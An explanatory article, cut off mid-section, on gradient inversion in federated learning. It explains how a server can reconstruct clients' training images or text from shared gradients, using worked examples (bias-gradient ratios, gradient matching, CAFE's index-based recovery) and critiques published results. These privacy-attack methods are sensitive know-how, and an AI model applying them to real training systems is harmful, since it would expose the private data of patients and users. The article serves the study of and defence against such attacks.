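# Recovering Training Data from Large-Batch Gradients: How It Works and How Architecture and Initialisation Affect the Risk

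## What does a training gradient reveal about the data?

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training inputs, such as photographs or sentences, from the gradients they produce during neural network training. It is mainly a concern in federated learning, where phones, hospitals or banks train one model together by sending a central server gradients computed from their data instead of the data itself. These gradients are usually summed or averaged over many examples into one aggregated gradient, which most people in the field long considered safe to share. Attacks published since 2019 have shown that it is not always safe, and more sceptical researchers have asked how often these attacks would work outside a laboratory.

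*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract by gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning, provided the risk is properly assessed.

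### Loss, gradients and batches

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are its weights and biases. To train an image classifier, we feed it a picture x with a known label y. A loss function L then measures the error in the network's output as a single number, which is larger for worse predictions. The gradient is the list of derivatives of L with respect to every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, and training repeats this step many thousands of times.

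In practice, each step uses a batch of B examples out of the N in the dataset, and the gradient for the step is the average of the B examples' gradients. This average has one number per network parameter, whether the batch contains one example or a thousand.

### Federated learning and its attackers

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with mobile phones in mind. In each training round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients (the participating devices), each client computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into a new model.

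What a client sends to the server depends on the protocol. In FedSGD, the client sends one gradient, averaged over its local examples. In FedAvg, it first takes several training steps, usually on small local batches, and then sends the net change in the model. FedAvg with a single step on the whole local dataset is equivalent to FedSGD. The difference between the protocols matters to an attacker because the server knows the exact weights at which a FedSGD gradient was computed, but it never receives the intermediate models whose gradients add up to a FedAvg update.

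The phones hold the same kind of record about different people, which makes this horizontal federated learning. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, give the example of two regional banks with similar business and few customers in common. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different features of the same people. One example is a bank that holds income and credit ratings and an online shop in the same city that holds browsing and purchase histories. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, consider the vertical kind more relevant for such companies, though researchers have studied it less. Unlike the phones, the bank and the shop must compute on the same customers at the same moment.

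Most of the literature assumes a passive, or honest-but-curious, server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow this server to store and analyse each user's updates separately, but not to alter the architecture or send out false weights. A malicious server changes the model or the protocol to make private data easier to recover. Secure aggregation and differential privacy are the two standard protections against both kinds of server. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or person can affect what a system releases, and engineers usually achieve it by clipping contributions and adding noise.

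Recovering data from a gradient is a different problem from attacking a finished model. Somebody who queries a finished classifier sees only its outputs, which reflect all N training examples and the whole course of training. From these outputs, an attacker can try to guess whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference) or to reconstruct typical training inputs (model inversion). Model inversion can also start from the finished parameters. Geiping and colleagues treat that as a limiting case of their own problem, one that is generally hard for deep networks without extra information. The server in federated learning has much more specific information, because it has the exact weights at one moment and how B particular examples would have changed them.

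McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. That is true, but an update can still reveal a lot. As they point out in a footnote, if the input is a list marking which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expected the sum of many gradients from a dense network to be harder to attack, but granted that attacks remained possible.

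### One neuron and one example

The footnote is a special case of a short identity, which holds for any fully connected layer, meaning a layer in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a bias. Take one neuron in such a layer. Before its activation function it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Write δ for ∂L/∂z, the derivative of the loss with respect to z for this one example. This is the neuron's sensitivity. A small change in the weight wⱼ moves z by xⱼ times as much, and a change in b moves z one for one, so the chain rule gives

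∂L/∂wⱼ = δ · xⱼ

∂L/∂b = δ

Dividing the weight gradient δxⱼ by the bias gradient δ leaves xⱼ. If the input is (2, 5) and the sensitivity δ is 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3. Someone who sees only those three numbers can recover the input exactly by computing 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 1.5/0.3 = 5. They don't need to know the label, the loss function or anything about the later layers. The footnote about typed words also follows, because a word that does not occur has xⱼ = 0, so its weight gradient is zero whatever δ is.

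Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) that an honest-but-curious server could learn local data from gradients, and *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) credits them with discovering the ratio. Geiping and colleagues generalised it with a proof that covers a fully connected layer at any depth, whatever layers come before and after it. If only fully connected layers come before it, the attacker can work back to the network's input, and needs only one layer with a bias to start. That layer's bias gradients and the known weights give the derivative of the loss at the layer below, which the attacker can use in place of the missing bias gradient there. If convolutional layers come first, as in most image classifiers, the ratio recovers only the internal representation that enters the fully connected layer, not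 the image.

The ratio fails in three situations. First, if the sensitivity is zero, both gradients are zero and the ratio is 0/0. This is common with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative z and so passes no derivative back, but recovery needs only one neuron with a non-zero sensitivity, and a layer may have hundreds of neurons. Second, if there is no bias gradient, the weight gradient gives the input only up to an unknown factor, so a weight gradient of (0.6, 1.5) could have come from the input (2, 5) or (4, 10). This matters little for an image, which is still recognisable with the wrong contrast. Third, if several examples contribute to the neuron's gradient, the numerator and denominator are both sums, so the ratio is a blend of inputs.

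The same algebra also reveals the label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can extract it with certainty from a single example's gradient when the model uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for classifiers. In the last layer, the loss's sensitivity to each class's output is the predicted probability of that class, minus one for the correct class. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the sensitivities are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the only negative value marks the true label. Many later attacks assume the labels are known.

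### Gradient matching

When convolutional layers stand between the image and the first fully connected layer, the attacker needs another way to get at the pixels. The usual one is gradient matching. The server has the model, so it can compute the gradient that any guessed image would have produced. It starts from a guess, typically random noise, compares the guess's gradient with the one it received, and adjusts the guess to bring the two closer, over and over. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field, give a general form that covers most versions. With g for the observed gradient and (x′ₖ, y′ₖ) for the guessed examples and labels, the attacker looks for the guesses that minimise

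D( (1/B) Σₖ ∇L(x′ₖ, y′ₖ), g ) + α · R(x′)

D is a distance between two gradients, R is a penalty on implausible inputs, and α sets the penalty's weight. Valadi and colleagues find that this core objective has hardly changed since 2019; later attacks differ mostly in what they assume the attacker knows or can do.

The first choice for D was the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between the two gradients' entries. It is zero only when the gradients are identical. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it ignores their length. It runs from 0 for gradients that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. If the gradient (0.6, 1.5, 0.3) from the worked example is doubled, its squared Euclidean distance from the original is 2.7, but its cosine distance is 0. Geiping and colleagues prefer cosine distance because they think the length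 of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while the direction carries the information about the example's content. The choice matters in practice because the gradients of a well-trained network are short.

For images, R is usually total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 has a total variation of 0, and a row with 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 has 1.6. Adding this term steers the search away from speckle and towards smooth regions with few edges, as in most photographs. The term is a general assumption about pictures and contains no information about the particular victim. It helps when many different guesses match the gradient about equally well.

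A gradient often has more entries than the data it was computed from. One of the small digit classifiers in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, and a digit image has 784 pixels, so a naive count gives the attacker about two thousand equations per unknown pixel. Geiping and colleagues caution that having more parameters than pixels does not guarantee recovery, because the relation between image and gradient is non-linear and can be badly conditioned (large changes in the image may barely change the gradient). In the extreme case, a network fits several images so well that all of their gradients are zero, and no attack on the gradients can tell the images apart.

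### The first attacks: 2019 and 2020

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, were the first to use gradient matching to recover whole training examples. Earlier work had used gradients to infer whether a record was in the batch, whether some property was present, or which words occurred, or to generate synthetic images that resembled a class. Zhu and colleagues adjusted image and label together to minimise the squared Euclidean distance between gradients, with no penalty term and no prior knowledge of the data. They recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces, nearly pixel for pixel. They also recovered sentences, with a few wrong words, from the gradients of the language model BERT.

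They tested their method only under narrow conditions. It needs second derivatives of the network, so they replaced the ReLU activations of their image classifier with smooth sigmoids and removed its strides (the steps by which convolutions shrink an image). The method worked for batches of up to eight images and for images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. They wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training, but every experiment used random, untrained weights.

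Geiping and colleagues tested this in *Inverting Gradients*, which replaced the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance and added a total variation term. It also changed the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the guess) from L-BFGS to Adam, which works better on ReLU networks. The comparison below gives the mean PSNR, a similarity score in decibels where higher is closer, for single images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs.

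| Network | Weights | Euclidean distance, L-BFGS | *Inverting Gradients* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network from the 2019 paper | untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small smooth network from the 2019 paper | trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet20-4 | untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet20-4 | trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older method is far better than Geiping and colleagues' method on the network Zhu and colleagues chose, with untrained weights. It fails in every other setting, even though Geiping and colleagues gave it eight or sixteen fresh starts per image and their own method only one. The newer method therefore mainly widened the range of settings in which images can be recovered, rather than improving the best reconstructions.

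The ablation in *Inverting Gradients* suggests that the improvement came mainly from changing the distance measure and the optimiser, though it covered only ten images and one trained network. Valadi and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the total-variation term. The full method scored 20.12 dB, and removing total variation lowered the score by 0.16 dB, well within the measurement error. Going back to the Euclidean distance lowered it by 5 dB, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it by 15 dB.

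The 2020 paper also tested the attack on full-size ImageNet photographs with a trained 152-layer network. Results varied widely between images. The attack recovered two photographs of a fish clearly, but almost nothing of one of a black swan. With an untrained network and a single image, a hundred local FedAvg training steps did not make the reconstruction worse. However, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports unsatisfactory results for the same attack under practical FedAvg settings, even when the server knows the client's training details and can simulate them precisely. Valadi and colleagues go further and judge this family of attacks unlikely to succeed against modern, performance-optimised image models under a passive server, even at a batch size of one. Their conclusion does not cover malicious servers or attackers with a learned model of the client's data.

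### When is a reconstruction good enough to matter?

Nearly all of these results come as image-similarity scores, and three of them recur. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) starts from the mean squared error between the pixels of the two images. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared error)

At 20 dB the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range, and at 40 dB by a hundredth. SSIM (structural similarity), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. For an original x and a reconstruction r, each window scores

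SSIM = (2μₓμᵣ + c₁)(2σₓᵣ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵣ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵣ² + c₂))

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵣ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The average over all windows is the score, and identical images get 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It feeds both images through a network already trained for another task, such as classification, and adds up the weighted squared differences between their normalised activations at several layers. Lower is closer.

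Zhang and colleagues built LPIPS because older scores miss differences that people notice immediately. For example, blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. They asked people which of two distorted patches was closer to an original and measured how often each score agreed. Pixel distance agreed 63.2% of the time and SSIM 63.1%, compared with 67% to 69% for off-the-shelf deep networks and 73.9% for people with one another. These results cast doubt on the claim in *Privacy Partitioning* (2018), a paper on protecting user images, that SSIM is highly consistent with human perception.

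Visual similarity to the original is also an imperfect measure of how much private information a reconstruction reveals. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, had five annotators judge each reconstructed image. For objects, the annotators had to name the class. For faces, they saw the original and the reconstruction together and said whether they showed the same person. The researchers then ranked 14 classification models by how much they leaked on CIFAR-100, a set of small object photographs, once according to the annotators and once according to each similarity score. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS. A value of 0.29 means that SSIM and the annotators agreed on the order of only about two in three pairs of models. These figures concern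 objects, so they are indirect evidence about faces, but the reason for the mismatch applies to both. A score averages over the whole image, while the details that identify a person may occupy a small part of it. A reconstruction can therefore score well when the background is right but the face is wrong, or score badly because a recognisable face has shifted by a few pixels.

In *Inverting Gradients*, reconstructions from the trained ResNet20-4 looked better than those from the untrained one, although their PSNR was about 6 dB lower. A giant panda came out clear but in the wrong place. An ambulance was among the failures, and the writing on its side, which might be the sensitive part of a real photograph, stayed hidden. A mean score over a whole batch would also be a poor guide to the few images that are recovered well. When Geiping and colleagues attacked the averaged gradient of 100 images,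 most of the results were unrecognisable, but a handful were easy to make out.

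## Why does averaging over many examples make recovery harder?

An aggregated gradient stays the same size as the batch grows, but the attacker has to find B times as many input values for a batch of B examples as for one. For the digit classifier mentioned earlier, once a batch reaches 2,122 images, it holds more pixel values than the gradient has entries, so the gradient alone can't uniquely determine every batch.

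Most attacks fail long before they reach that limit, so a shortage of equations can't be the only reason recovery is hard. Averaging causes four difficulties: there are too few independent equations, the examples' contributions blend together, the gradient doesn't determine the order of the examples, and the search easily gets stuck.

### Too few independent equations

A gradient contains less information than its number of entries suggests, because many entries are redundant. A fully connected layer with 512 neurons and 3,072 inputs has about 1.57 million weights, each with one gradient entry. For a single example, every row of the weight gradient is the same input multiplied by a different sensitivity, so all 1.57 million entries can be computed from 3,072 input values and 512 sensitivities.

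Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning*, proved for a one-layer network that a large enough batch always has more unknowns than constraints, so the true images can't be the only solution. They also ran an existing attack on 128 CIFAR-10 images for 50,000 steps. It matched the gradient closely, but many of the reconstructed images were blurred and looked little like the originals. They interpreted this as several solutions fitting one gradient, but because the match wasn't exact, an unfinished search could also explain the result.

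Some training methods give the attacker fewer equations. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), clients train small add-on matrices instead of the whole model and share only those gradients. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked a small vision transformer that clients fine-tuned with LoRA on 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. An attack using a pre-trained image generator reached a PSNR of 15.77 dB at B = 1 and 12.10 dB at B = 4. When the server also prescribed extra trainable parameters that encode each image patch's position, the scores rose to 25.91 and 20.97 dB. The gains were smaller at B = 16 and 32. The researchers call this server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture openly, but it has more power than the server in Geiping and colleagues' work, which could not alter the architecture.

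### Mixed contributions

The neuron from earlier received the input (2, 5) with a sensitivity of 0.3. A second training example gives it the input (4, 1) with a sensitivity of 0.1.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 | (2, 5) |
| Second example | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | (4, 1) |
| Sum | (1.0, 1.6) | 0.4 | (2.5, 4.0) |

The ratio of the sums, (2.5, 4.0), matches neither input. Dividing both sums by B = 2 gives (0.5, 0.8) and 0.2, which have the same ratio. Adding the gradients together therefore provides all the protection, and dividing by B adds none.

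*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the ratio is always a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that add up to 1. Each example's weight is its share of the total sensitivity, here 0.75 and 0.25. Shares can be negative, and if the second sensitivity were −0.1, the ratio would be (1, 7), which doesn't lie between the two inputs.

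The attacker sees three numbers here but has six unknowns (four input values and two sensitivities), so other pairs of inputs also fit. For example, the inputs (2, 5) and (3, 3), each with a sensitivity of 0.2, give the same sums.

More neurons help the attacker because each one blends the same B inputs in different proportions. With enough neurons, the attacker can work out the space of all possible blends, and usually B as well, since B is the number of independent directions in the weight gradient. But the attacker still can't tell which points in that space are the real inputs without something more, such as a neuron that only one example activates.

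### Interchangeable order and a difficult search

A sum is the same in any order, so a batch of eight distinct examples has 8! = 40,320 equally correct arrangements. This doesn't protect anyone's privacy, because a recovered photograph is just as revealing wherever it appears in the batch, but it does make an attack's success harder to measure. A perfect but shuffled reconstruction would score badly if compared with the originals position by position, so *FEDLAD* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2024), a benchmark of these attacks, pairs each reconstruction with its most similar original before scoring.

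Having many equally valid orderings of the batch may also slow the search. Zhu and colleagues found that their 2019 attack converged too slowly when applied directly to batches, and they attributed this to the number of orderings. For example, a guess halfway between "cat, dog" and "dog, cat" is two copies of a cat-dog blend, which is not a solution. The attack converged faster when they updated one guessed image at a time. Assigning a known label to each guess removes the ambiguity about order, except among images of the same class.

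Even with the order settled, the search is hard because deep networks are non-linear and the matching objective has many local minima. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* contains a theorem in which the upper bound on reconstruction error grows with the square root of B. This offers only limited support, because the theorem assumes an objective with a single minimum, an assumption that fails when two different images share a label. The theorem also bounds the total error over the batch, which would grow with the square root of B even if the error per pixel stayed the same. The paper's experiments are better evidence, as Geiping and colleagues' attack on a ResNet-18 performed worse as batches grew towards 64, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (both 32 by 32 pixels) and on ImageNet (224 by 224).

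Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CI-Net, helps to show how much of this difficulty comes from a lack of information and how much from a poor search. Instead of adjusting pixels, it adjusts the weights of an untrained convolutional network that outputs the whole batch. Such networks produce natural-looking images more readily than noise. The researchers attacked a ResNet-18 whose activations they had replaced with sigmoids, and they assumed known labels. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, CI-Net reached a PSNR of 31.40 dB, while Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 8.03 dB. At B = 256, CI-Net reached 34.11 dB. On 24 ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels, its PSNR fell to 19.64 dB, but no rival attack exceeded 8.03 dB.

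So in that network, the averaged gradient of 128 images contained enough information to recover them, and the older attacks failed because their search methods were poor. The result does not carry over to ordinary networks. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* reports that CI-Net works only with sigmoid activations, which modern image classifiers rarely use.

### How labels and image priors narrow the search

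For one example, the negative entry in the last layer's bias gradient marks the label. For a batch, each entry mixes all the examples. If n of the B examples belong to a given class, that class's entry is

g = (sum of the B predicted probabilities for the class − n) / B

Suppose an untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, and three images in a batch of eight show cats. The entry for "cat" is then (0.8 − 3)/8 = −0.275. An attacker who guesses that the eight "cat" probabilities sum to 0.8 can solve for n = 3. In a trained network the probabilities differ from image to image, so the guess is less reliable.

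Methods for recovering these counts therefore need assumptions. *GDBR* (2024) assumes that the predicted probabilities, and the features inside the network, vary little within the batch. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) estimates each class's typical gradient from public sketches and uses it to count labels in a FedAvg update. In a run with ten clients, this method completely missed the classes "sun" and "cloud", which occurred six and eight times. The model classified most of the public sketches correctly, so their gradients were small, whereas a few confident mistakes dominated the private gradients.

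Knowing the labels can make recovery much more accurate. Bouros and Liavas tried to recover the internal representations of ImageNet images from a trained VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. For one version of their attack at B = 128, the cosine similarity between the recovered and true representations was 0.676 with unknown labels and 0.982 with known labels.

Repeated labels still make recovery harder when the attacker knows how many images have each label, because images of the same class tend to produce similar gradients. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* compares the gradient of one image with that of its whole batch. The cosine similarity was −0.03 when no other image shared its label, 0.74 when one did and 0.95 when three did. If two images' gradients point in nearly the same direction, moving content from one image to the other barely changes the sum, so the attacker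 can't tell which image the content came from.

Image priors, which are assumptions about what pictures look like, rule out some of the false solutions. Total variation is one, and a generator trained on similar pictures is a stronger one. But a prior can also favour the wrong images. The true images match the gradient perfectly, but total variation still penalises their edges, so a smoother false batch with a slightly wrong gradient can have a lower total loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and in their experiments the problem became worse in large batches.

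### GradInversion

In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) combined label recovery with several priors in an attack called GradInversion. They tested it on a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, using batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Earlier attacks had struggled on ImageNet with more than one image per batch.

GradInversion first recovers the labels. It ranks the classes by their most negative entry in the last layer's weight gradient and takes the top B. This lists each class at most once, so it assumes that no label repeats. On batches without repeats, it was 99.5% accurate at B = 8 and 98.1% at B = 96. Yin and colleagues argue that random batches much smaller than ImageNet's 1,000 classes generally satisfy the assumption. The assumption is reasonable for eight images, but if the classes are equally common, about two in three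 random batches of 48 contain a repeat.

The attack then starts from noise and matches gradients by Euclidean distance, penalising rough or extreme pixels. Its strongest prior comes from batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their mean and variance over the batch. In the main experiments, the server receives these statistics for the private batch along with the gradient, and the right images must reproduce them at every such layer. The attack also runs from several random starts at once. Objects tend to appear in slightly different places on each run, so the attack aligns the resulting images and penalises any that stray from the consensus.

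At B = 8, the results were as follows.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, for comparison | 9.96 | 1.351 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10.25 | 1.319 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 11.70 | 0.749 |
| GradInversion, stored statistics only | 11.24 | 0.633 |
| GradInversion, the private batch's statistics | 12.93 | 0.484 |

Much of the advantage depends on those private statistics. When it uses only the averages stored in the network, GradInversion has a lower PSNR than Geiping and colleagues' attack, though a better LPIPS. Even the best result is only 3 dB above noise, so the typical pixel is off by more than a fifth of the full range. Many of the published reconstructions are still easy to recognise, which is another reason not to rely on PSNR alone.

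Yin and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called Image Identifiability Precision. For each reconstruction, they used a network's features to find the most similar image in the original dataset, then counted how often that image was the true original. The share of correct matches fell as batches grew, but was still about 28% at a batch size of 48, measured on 240 test images. The share nearly doubled when they built the batches from the images with the largest gradient in each class, so an average over random images understates the risk to some people's data.

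The abstract's claim that the attack recovers all the individual images with high fidelity is hard to reconcile with the 28% figure. The paper's reconstructions also have a missing diver and bird, blurred text, and faces with the right features in the wrong places. However, the limit of 48 came from the memory of the researchers' graphics card, and they did not show that the attack stops working there.

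### Gradient matching since GradInversion

Baglin and colleagues tested GradInversion on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, over 10,000 training steps. At B = 8, it scored 20.17 dB on CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and 12.53 dB on ImageNet (224 by 224). On CIFAR-10 at B = 16 and 32, its score fell to about the level of the 2019 and 2020 attacks. The researchers attribute this to repeated labels, but that is probably only part of the reason, since a random batch of eight from ten equally common classes already contains a repeat about 98% of the time. They also gave each attack only 50 steps, compared with 20,000 in Yin and colleagues' experiments, so the low scores may partly result from stopping the search early.

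Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without label recovery in *MAGIA*. Their attack compares the observed gradient with that of the whole guessed batch and that of a random subset of the guesses, which they hope will bring out signals from individual images. On LeNet with B = 40, MAGIA scored 19.67 dB on CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels) and 19.17 dB on FEMNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten characters. The best rivals scored 16.82 and 18.00 dB, so MAGIA improved on them, but by less than the paper suggests when it states that competing methods largely fail.

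It's also doubtful that the subsets are responsible for the gain. On CIFAR-100, removing the subset comparison lowered reconstruction quality by only 1 dB, while removing a scaling factor in front of the matching term lowered it by 9 dB. For a fixed subset size that factor is a constant, so it can't change which images match the gradient best. But it does change the relative weight of the smoothness penalty, which may explain most of the gain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the attack still fails on overly large batches, and that most work in the field uses low-resolution data and simple networks.

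Bouros and Liavas provide the most systematic recent measurements. They trained a network with three fully connected layers and attacked it without knowing the labels, first with Geiping and colleagues' method and then with the same method plus a penalty that keeps the guesses close to the space of possible blends. The table gives LPIPS scores for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and Tiny-ImageNet (64 by 64), where a lower score means a closer match to the original image. LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that lets a small signal through for negative values.

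| Data, activation and attack | B = 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, Geiping and colleagues | 0.206 | 0.350 | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, added penalty | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.474 | 0.587 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LeakyReLU, Geiping and colleagues | 0.115 | 0.192 | 0.329 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LeakyReLU, added penalty | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.331 |

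Both attacks eventually fail as batches grow, but the batch size at which they fail varies widely. On CIFAR-10, the added penalty stops helping much between 64 and 128 images, while on Tiny-ImageNet with LeakyReLU it still works well at 128. This network is easier to attack because its first layer combines raw pixels rather than the output of earlier convolutions.

The attacker doesn't need to know B exactly either. At B = 16 on CIFAR-10, the penalised attack's LPIPS improved from 0.161 to 0.034 when the attacker assumed 32 images, because the spare guesses left room for duplicates. However, the researchers scored only the best 16 reconstructions, which assumes the attacker can recognise and discard the bad ones.

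### How large is a large batch?

Zhu and colleagues could recover at most eight images at once in 2019, and Zhou and colleagues call a batch of 40 large. These figures are hard to compare because the images differ so much in size. The number of unknown pixel values, counting three colour channels, gives a better idea of the size of the task.

| Attack | Images | B | Unknown values |
|---|---|---|---|
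| MAGIA | CIFAR-100, 32 × 32 | 40 | 122,880 |
| CI-Net | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 256 | 786,432 |
| Bouros and Liavas | Tiny-ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 256 | 3,145,728 |
| CI-Net | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 24 | 4,718,592 |
| GradInversion | ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 48 | 7,225,344 |

GradInversion's 48 photographs contain almost 60 times as many unknown pixel values as MAGIA's 40 images. The attackers also had different information. GradInversion's attacker had the private batch's statistics, and CI-Net's had the labels.

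For text, the number of sentences is an even poorer guide to how hard recovery will be. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) explains that a leading attack on language models checks whether a candidate token (a word or piece of a word) fits the space spanned by the first layer's gradient. The check stops working once the batch has as many tokens as the model's internal representation has dimensions, because every candidate then fits. A few long documents can therefore be a larger batch than many short messages. The same paper reports that subtracting the gradients of sentences already recovered made it possible to recover more, which is direct evidence that the mixing had hidden them.

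A large batch defeats many attacks that search for images by gradient matching, particularly when the network is deep with ordinary activations and the batch contains repeated labels. But a large batch alone does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker may be able to avoid the search. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) used algebra to recover 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, from an honestly trained network with a passive server. The 2021 attack CAFE uses a server's knowledge of which examples each gradient covers.

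## How do known data indices and internal representations make large batches recoverable?

*CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids the mixing problem by combining many aggregated gradients that cover the same examples in different groupings. The attack, whose name is short for "catastrophic data leakage in vertical federated learning", recovered up to 800 images from batches of as many as 100. However, it needed thousands of gradients, and the model's weights never changed in the main tests.

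### One list of examples, many rounds

Suppose four clinics hold different test results for the same N patients. The model needs all four parts of a patient's record to make a prediction, so every clinic must use the same B patients in each round. To coordinate this, the server sends the clinics the same list of record numbers, a step that Jin and colleagues call data index alignment. Vertical training requires this step, which also reveals to the server exactly which examples each gradient covers. The server needs only numbers that refer to the same patients from round to round, not the patients' names.

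In this version of the protocol, the server also sends out the model's weights. The participants exchange intermediate results, compute the gradient of the batch's average loss and upload it. The server is passive, but after each round it has the weights, the indices of the B examples in the batch and one aggregated gradient. In horizontal federated learning, clients usually draw their own batches, so the server doesn't have the indices. CAFE would work there too if it did, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attack a single round without them.

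An example in the CAFE paper's appendix shows why overlapping batches help. Suppose a dataset has three images and every batch contains all three. Two false images might have gradients with the same sum as those of true images 1 and 2, and the attacker would have no reason to reject them. With batches of two, the false images must also match the gradient for images 1 and 3 and the gradient for images 2 and 3, which they generally won't.

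### Step one: separating the sensitivities

CAFE starts with the bias gradients of the first fully connected layer, each of which is the average of one neuron's sensitivities δ over the batch. Take one neuron, three examples and batches of two. The server multiplies each average by B = 2 and gets these sums:

δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.4

δ₁ + δ₃ = 0.1

δ₂ + δ₃ = −0.1

Each sensitivity appears in two of the three equations, so adding the equations and halving the result gives the sum of all three sensitivities, 0.2. Subtracting each pair's sum from 0.2 gives the sensitivity of the example not in that pair: δ₃ = −0.2, δ₂ = 0.1 and δ₁ = 0.3.

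A layer with m neurons gives m such systems of equations, each with N unknowns. Every round adds one equation per neuron, so pinning down all the sensitivities of 800 images takes at least 800 rounds, whatever the batch size. CAFE doesn't solve the equations in one go. It keeps a table V of guessed sensitivities, with one row per example, and after each round it adjusts V to reduce

‖Vᵀs − ∇b‖²

Here ∇b is the layer's bias gradient, and s is a list of N zeros and ones that marks which examples were in the batch. V includes the factor 1/B.

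The paper's first theorem shows that if B is less than N and the weights stay fixed, the objective averaged over random batches is strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it in every direction. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent then converges to the true sensitivities with probability 1.

The condition on B matters because a server that always uses the whole dataset keeps getting the same equation. In the example, it would only ever see δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ = 0.2. The true values fit that sum, but so do 0.2, 0 and 0, and further rounds add nothing. The same limit appears in the proof, where the eigenvalues imply that the objective's smallest curvature is

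2B(N − B) / (N(N − 1))

This is positive for any B below N and zero at B = N. For N = 800, it is about 0.095 at B = 40 but only 0.0025 at B = 799. The theorem therefore covers batches that contain almost the whole dataset, but separating them would be very slow.

The weights have to stay fixed because the sensitivities depend on them. Suppose a training step after the first round changes δ₁ from 0.3 to 0.25 but doesn't change the other two. The second sum is then 0.05, and solving the three equations gives 0.275, 0.125 and −0.225, which are all wrong even though only one sensitivity changed.

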